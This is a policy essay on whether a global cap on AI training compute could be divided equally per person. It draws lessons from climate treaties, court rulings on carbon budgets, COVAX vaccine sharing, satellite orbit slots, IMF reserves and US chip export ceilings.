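The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits only for industrialised countries, as percentages of each country's 1990 emissions: 92% for the European Union, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan and 108% for Australia. Negotiators haggled over each number but always started from what the country already emitted, so the limits roughly grandfathered existing emissions. Russia's limit was 100%, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut its emissions by more than a third, which left it with a large surplus to sell. On the last night of the talks, Indian and African delegates argued that emissions trading should start from per-capita entitlements. An American delegate replied that such ideas might belong in a later agreement.

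No later climate agreement adopted equal per-capita emission shares. The simplest reason is that the United States would have lost heavily. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Shortly before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, a German government advisory council calculated equal per-capita national shares of a global budget of 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2010 to 2050. At their existing emission rates, the United States would use up its share in six years, Germany in ten, China in 24 and India in 88.

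Developing countries also had different interests. China's emissions per person passed the world average in the mid-2000s and the European Union's around 2013, so an equal yearly amount per person would have limited China's growth. Chinese experts preferred to count past emissions too. If B is everything the world may ever emit, p a country's share of population and E what it has emitted so far, then:

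remaining share = (p × B) − E

Suppose B is 100 and Arden, with a tenth of the people, has already emitted 40. Its remaining share is 10 − 40 = −30, so it would have to buy 30 from other countries before emitting anything more. This favors countries that developed late, but it makes a treaty even harder for Arden to sign.

Per-person figures still caused a dispute at the Copenhagen conference. Developing countries calculated that a leaked Danish draft agreement would let people in rich countries emit 2.67 tonnes each in 2050 and people in poor countries 1.44. The dispute damaged trust in the hosts, and the conference ended without a binding treaty.

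Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own emissions pledge and decides what counts as fair, instead of receiving a share of a global total. Verfassungsblog's *The Meaning of Carbon Budget within a Wide Margin of Appreciation* (2024) explains that countries chose this method because attempts to allocate a carbon budget from above had failed.

As with training compute, a few countries produce most of the world's emissions and would lose most from equal shares. But the United States produced a little under a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide at the time of Kyoto, and it now has 72% of the AI compute, so it would have more to lose and more power to block a deal. Climate negotiators agreed on a temperature goal, which let them keep disagreeing about how many tonnes the whole world could emit. To cap compute, countries would have to agree on the world total first.

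### Per-capita budgets in court

Judges have since made some use of the equal per-capita rule that negotiators rejected. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered complaints that the national climate law allowed too many emissions before 2031 and left too few for later. An official advisory council had estimated what the country could still emit by giving it a share of a world carbon budget equal to its 1.1% share of world population. For a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, this left Germany 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards.

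The court estimated that the law would let Germany emit a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030, leaving less than 1 billion for all later years. Germany produces about 2% of the world's emissions, so a formula based on present use would have given it a share almost twice as large.

The judges did not treat 6.7 billion tonnes as a legal limit, because they held that the constitution prescribes no particular way of sharing the world's budget and that estimates of the budget were too uncertain to serve as an exact benchmark. But they said lawmakers had to take the estimate into account and could not escape their duty by arguing that Germany's share was impossible to determine. They struck down part of the law because it risked forcing drastic cuts on people after 2030 without planning for those cuts. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% cut to a 65% cut.

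The European Court of Human Rights (2024) used a per-capita figure in a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women. The association had estimated that Switzerland could emit another 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 if everyone in the world had the same allowance. That is about 0.11%, Switzerland's share of the world's population, of the 400 billion tonnes that climate scientists had estimated the world could still emit with a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming. Under its existing plans, Switzerland would use up this allowance by around 2034. The court observed that the country was allowing itself more than even equal shares would give it.

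The court ruled against Switzerland because it had missed its earlier targets, left gaps in its legislation and failed to quantify its remaining emissions, not because it had exceeded an equal share. The judges were not convinced by the Swiss government's argument that there was no established method for calculating a national emissions budget, and they cited the German decision with approval. As Verfassungsblog points out, the association itself thought equal shares too generous to Switzerland, because they ignore its wealth and past emissions. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

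The per-capita rule has done better in court than in negotiations, probably because a court can apply it to one country without other countries' agreement. A court also needs only a rough answer to whether a country is taking far too much. If a compute treaty set a world total but no national shares, critics could multiply the total by each country's share of world population and complain in the same way. They can't do this now because there is no agreed world total.

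### COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccines are the clearest case of international organisations dividing something valuable by head count. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi and other bodies set up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. According to the Pulitzer Center, the WHO planned for every country to first receive enough to vaccinate 3% of its people, mainly health and care workers, and then more until it had enough for 20%. Countries at greater risk would get doses faster only after that.

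The WHO argued for starting with population largely on practical grounds. Nobody knew when a vaccine would arrive or where the epidemic would be worst by then, and governments were more likely to join if they knew what they would get. The plan also addressed two problems that a compute treaty would face. It reserved some doses for refugees and others whom governments might leave out. If a country couldn't yet use its doses, other countries could have them, and it would catch up later. A compute treaty could similarly lend out the permissions of a country with a weak electricity grid and repay them once the grid improved.

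Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) objected that countries with equal populations may have very unequal needs. By the end of 2020 New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19, while Peru had recorded more than 37,000. The first phase of the WHO's plan would give Peru about six and a half times as many doses as New Zealand, in proportion to its population.

*An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation* called dividing vaccines among countries by population "seriously flawed", along with a rival proposal to divide them by each country's number of health workers, old people and sick people. Its Fair Priority Model would first send each dose where it prevented the most years of life lost, then aim to reduce poverty and other economic harm, and finally to stop transmission. The paper defended the model on the basis of equal moral concern for individuals, the same value that supporters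 of equal shares invoke. However, the model requires much more information than equal shares, and governments could dispute every estimate of how many deaths a dose would prevent.

The objection soon mattered in practice. The Associated Press reported that in June 2021 COVAX sent about 530,000 doses to Britain, which had already vaccinated most of its adults, and less than half as many to all of Africa. Britain had paid to take part and was entitled to its doses.

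The larger problem was that COVAX controlled little of the supply. Rich countries could buy directly from manufacturers, and many had signed contracts before COVAX was ready. Canada alone ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. India, where COVAX expected to get much of its supply, restricted exports in March 2021 to deal with its own epidemic. By December, the group that checked COVAX's allocations had approved only 730 million doses, equal to about 9% of the roughly 8 billion given worldwide, according to WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*. Donors had also earmarked many of their doses for particular countries, regardless of the formula.

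COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. According to Gavi, 950 million were for lower-income countries, up to 950 million for countries that paid their own way, and up to 100 million for people in humanitarian settings. COVAX delivered about 910 million, a third of them in December, according to Press Herald's *Covax facility delivered over 309 million doses in December* (2022). Lower-income countries came much closer to their target. An evaluation summarised by 3ie, a nonprofit that studies development programmes, found that they received 833 million doses, 88% of what COVAX had planned for them.

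They got so many partly because COVAX stopped allocating doses by population. By late 2021 it was directing its limited supply, where it could, to countries where few people had been vaccinated. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, according to Gavi (2023). In lower-income countries 57% of people had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. Gavi estimates that the scheme prevented 2.7 million deaths in those countries, but that estimate can't show whether another formula would have saved more people.

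Vaccines are like AI chips in that a few companies make them and the governments of producing countries can stop exports. But a country needs a limited number of vaccines, so once most Canadians had been vaccinated, Canada could give away its surplus with little sacrifice. The United States is unlikely ever to have all the compute it wants. A compute treaty also couldn't leave nine-tenths of the supply outside the formula, as COVAX did, because then it wouldn't cap the world supply.

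### Places for satellites

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears to stay still and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Satellites that use the same frequency interfere with each other if they are too close together, which limits how many can share the orbit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, traditionally let countries register places in the order they applied.

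Developing countries feared that every good orbital position would be taken before they could afford a satellite. In 1976 several equatorial countries, including Colombia, Ecuador and Kenya, claimed to own the orbit above their territory. Other governments rejected that claim but agreed to reserve some capacity. The United States objected that reserved positions would sit empty.

The satellite reservations were made per country, regardless of population. A 1977 plan for television satellites gave most countries in Europe and Africa five channels each. Luxembourg and France both got five, though France had nearly 150 times as many people. A second plan in 1988 guaranteed every ITU member at least one place in orbit, with a fixed block of frequencies for communications covering its territory.

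These guarantees have lasted, but many countries have never used theirs. Interference from other operators' satellites made some of the reserved places almost useless, and in 2023 the ITU gave around forty countries, many of them African, new television capacity to replace what they had lost. The satellite industry grew mostly outside the plans. Luxembourg became a leading satellite country through a company that broadcasts on other frequencies, and SpaceX's thousands of Starlink satellites fly in low orbits, where no country has a guaranteed place.

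Tonga instead applied for 16 orbital positions around 1988 under the ordinary first-come rules, although it had no satellites, and kept about six after other operators protested. A company in which the king's daughter was a major shareholder then leased them to foreigners. A small state could likewise earn money by leasing its compute permissions, and its citizens might find that money just as hard to get.

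A place in orbit, like a permission to train, is a right to use equipment that the holder must still buy. The plans were relatively easy to accept because they set aside capacity for the future and left most existing satellites where they were. Under a compute cap at or below the present stock, all the capacity would already be in use. The nearest equivalent would be to reserve a small quota for each country and auction the rest. The definition of compute would also need to be broad, or companies might shift to chips it didn't cover, much as satellite companies moved to other orbits.

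### Reserves at the IMF

In August 2021 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created reserves worth $650 billion and distributed them to its member countries. The reserves, called special drawing rights, are entries in the IMF's accounts that a government can exchange for dollars, euros or other major currencies held by another member. The government then pays interest on the amount it has exchanged.

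No company makes special drawing rights, so no producer has a claim to them. They have value because governments have agreed to honour them. Permissions under a compute cap would be similar in this important respect. If having no producer were enough to lead governments to equal shares, we might expect them to divide special drawing rights equally.

Instead, the IMF divides them by quota, the size of each country's financial stake in the fund. Its formula for calculating quotas is

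(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

with each term expressed as a share of the world total. Openness means the size of a country's international payments and receipts, and variability means how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of the largest economies. Population doesn't appear. The formula doesn't bind anyone either, because members negotiate the actual quotas, and China's is only about half what the formula suggests.

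African countries received about $33 billion between them, or 5% of the total, though they had nearly 18% of the world's people.

| | Received | Per person | Share by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $33 billion | $24 | $114 billion |
| United States | $113 billion | $340 | $27 billion |

African finance ministers had asked for new reserves early in the pandemic. The Trump administration refused in 2020, partly because most of the money would go to large economies that didn't need it. The Biden administration agreed in 2021 to an amount just small enough not to need approval from Congress. Rich countries then promised to pass on $100 billion of their reserves to poorer ones, though mostly as loans.

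Developing countries had been asking for a different formula since around 1970, when some proposed using new reserves as development aid. They could not impose one because a new distribution needs 85% of the votes at the IMF, and the United States, with about 16.5%, can block it alone. The United States would have at least as much power over a compute cap, because a cap that excluded its chips would leave out most of the world's supply.

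### Ceilings on American chips

The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the only case that concerned compute itself. It measured chips by a score that multiplies their speed by the length of the numbers they process. Most countries could each import chips with a total score of up to 790 million through 2027. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s.

India and Switzerland had the same ceiling, although India has about 160 times as many people.

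| | Population | Ceiling in H100s | Per million people | If the two ceilings were pooled and split by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 49,900 | 34 | 99,200 |
| Switzerland | 9.0 million | 49,900 | 5,600 | 600 |

An equal share of the current world stock would be about 2,400 H100-equivalents per million people. Per person, Switzerland's ceiling was more than twice that share, and India's was about a seventieth of it.

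The equal ceiling applied only to countries that were neither close US allies nor barred from buying chips, and for them it was a starting point for bargaining with Washington. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count toward the ceiling.

American officials wrote the rule to keep advanced chips away from China and to keep most of the world's AI computing in the United States and allied countries, not to be fair to importers. Nvidia and several governments on the list opposed it. The Polish government protested at being placed below Germany and France, and Swiss officials raised the issue of their own ceiling with Washington. They wanted to join the countries without a limit. A ceiling based on population would have been far lower for Switzerland.

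In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The same week, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The rule had set the country's starting limit at a tenth of that number for the whole period to 2027.

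Because the Diffusion Rule never took effect, it can't show how countries would have lived with equal ceilings. It does show that a government that controls the chip supply can write national limits for other countries into law, and may drop them when individual deals look more attractive. A treaty would be harder to abandon than one country's regulation, but it would require the United States to accept a limit on itself, which the Diffusion Rule did not.

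### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments discussed access to compute repeatedly in 2026, but the prominent proposals concerned getting more of it, not dividing a fixed amount.

At India's AI summit in February, a working group led by India, Kenya and Egypt proposed a platform called Maitri, through which countries could share computing, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the group, said in a session covered by Digital Watch that most countries wanted agency in AI as well as access to it. Maitri would be voluntary and non-binding. Countries could adopt the parts that suited them, but none would have a right to a stated amount of computing.

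Other speakers doubted that hardware should come first. Vilas Dhar, who runs an American foundation, asked whether poor countries should put computing ahead of supplying their people with energy. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance said that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share computing. Such delays are a serious problem for a chatbot, but much less of one for a training run that lasts weeks. Shikoh Gitau made the most specific request, for 1.5 million GPU-hours for Africa, which she was negotiating with the UN's development agency and Italy. About 170 GPUs running for a year would provide that.

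In July, China offered developing countries training and infrastructure at its World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports calls for more cooperation between rich and poor countries. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued against regulating "at the very beginning", because countries first needed a chance to take part in the AI economy. He was not speaking for a government, but his worry would apply to a cap on compute. A country that hopes to buy more chips may see a global cap as a threat, even if the treaty gives it a larger share than it has now.

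President Emmanuel Macron of France came closest to proposing that countries hold compute in common. GZERO Media reports that, during a week of AI talks at the United Nations, he called on countries such as India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment to depend less on the United States and China. Those countries and France have about 22% of the world's people, so equal shares under a cap at today's stock would entitle them to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. All countries outside the United States and China together now have between 2 million and 3.6 million. The lower figure assumes GZERO Media is right that the two control 90% of computing power, and the higher one is based on Epoch AI's figures. Macron's partners would therefore gain far more from equal shares than from combining what they own, but only if the United States agreed to a cap.

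*Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) summarises a February meeting at Duke University where speakers said that a shared pool would need rules on membership, contributions and allocation, and warned that the largest contributors might dictate who got what. India would have almost four-fifths of the people in Macron's group but might supply a much smaller share of the money. It could end up trying to persuade France and Canada to accept equal per-capita shares before it tried to persuade the United States.

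Governments may want per-capita entitlements even though they had not asked for them. Nobody had offered them a cap to divide, and countries rarely ask for a share of something that doesn't exist. In the climate talks, India demanded equal shares after proposals to limit emissions. It might well demand equal shares of compute if the United States and China ever proposed a limit.

### What existing holders had to give up

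The formulas differ, but the ones that governments adopted have something in common: they took little from countries that already had a lot.

| What governments divided | Rule | What the largest holders gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions under Kyoto | Negotiated percentages of 1990 levels | About 5% on average |
| COVAX vaccines | Population, for the first 20% | Money, but not their own vaccine orders |
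| Satellite places | A guaranteed minimum for each state | Some future places |
| IMF reserves | Economic weight | Nothing |
| American chip exports | The same ceiling for most importers | Some sales, but no chips of their own |
| Compute capped at today's stock | Equal per person | 94% of American compute, before any trade |

The last row is hypothetical, and none of the others comes close to it. If countries could trade permissions, the United States could keep its chips by buying more permissions. But the climate talks also considered trade, and the United States still never accepted per-capita entitlements.

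The formulas also tend to divide goods the way decision-making power was divided. ITU members have one vote each, and the ITU guaranteed each of them a place. The IMF bases votes mostly on economic weight, and it divided the new reserves the same way. The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule alone and exempted itself. COVAX is a partial exception, because health officials designed its formula and countries could accept or decline it. No major international body gives countries votes in proportion to their populations, so there may be no forum where a per-capita rule would have a natural majority.

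Five cases can't establish either pattern. All five are well known and reached the point where governments discussed a formula, so countries that settled a division quietly, or gave up before anyone proposed one, would be missing. The cases also differ in too many ways for any comparison to isolate the effect of population. Emissions are harmful by-products, vaccines save lives and reserves are money. A different selection could be more favorable to per-capita rules. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person. Negotiators used a per-capita number to decide who could wait, and had large users cut from their existing levels.

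A fairer test would start with every treaty that limits the total amount of something, whether or not the negotiators discussed population, and record which rules each government proposed, which it accepted and how much it stood to lose. Fisheries agreements would supply many of the cases, since countries have been dividing catches for decades. The test would at least show whether large holders ever accept a formula that imposes a heavy loss on them.
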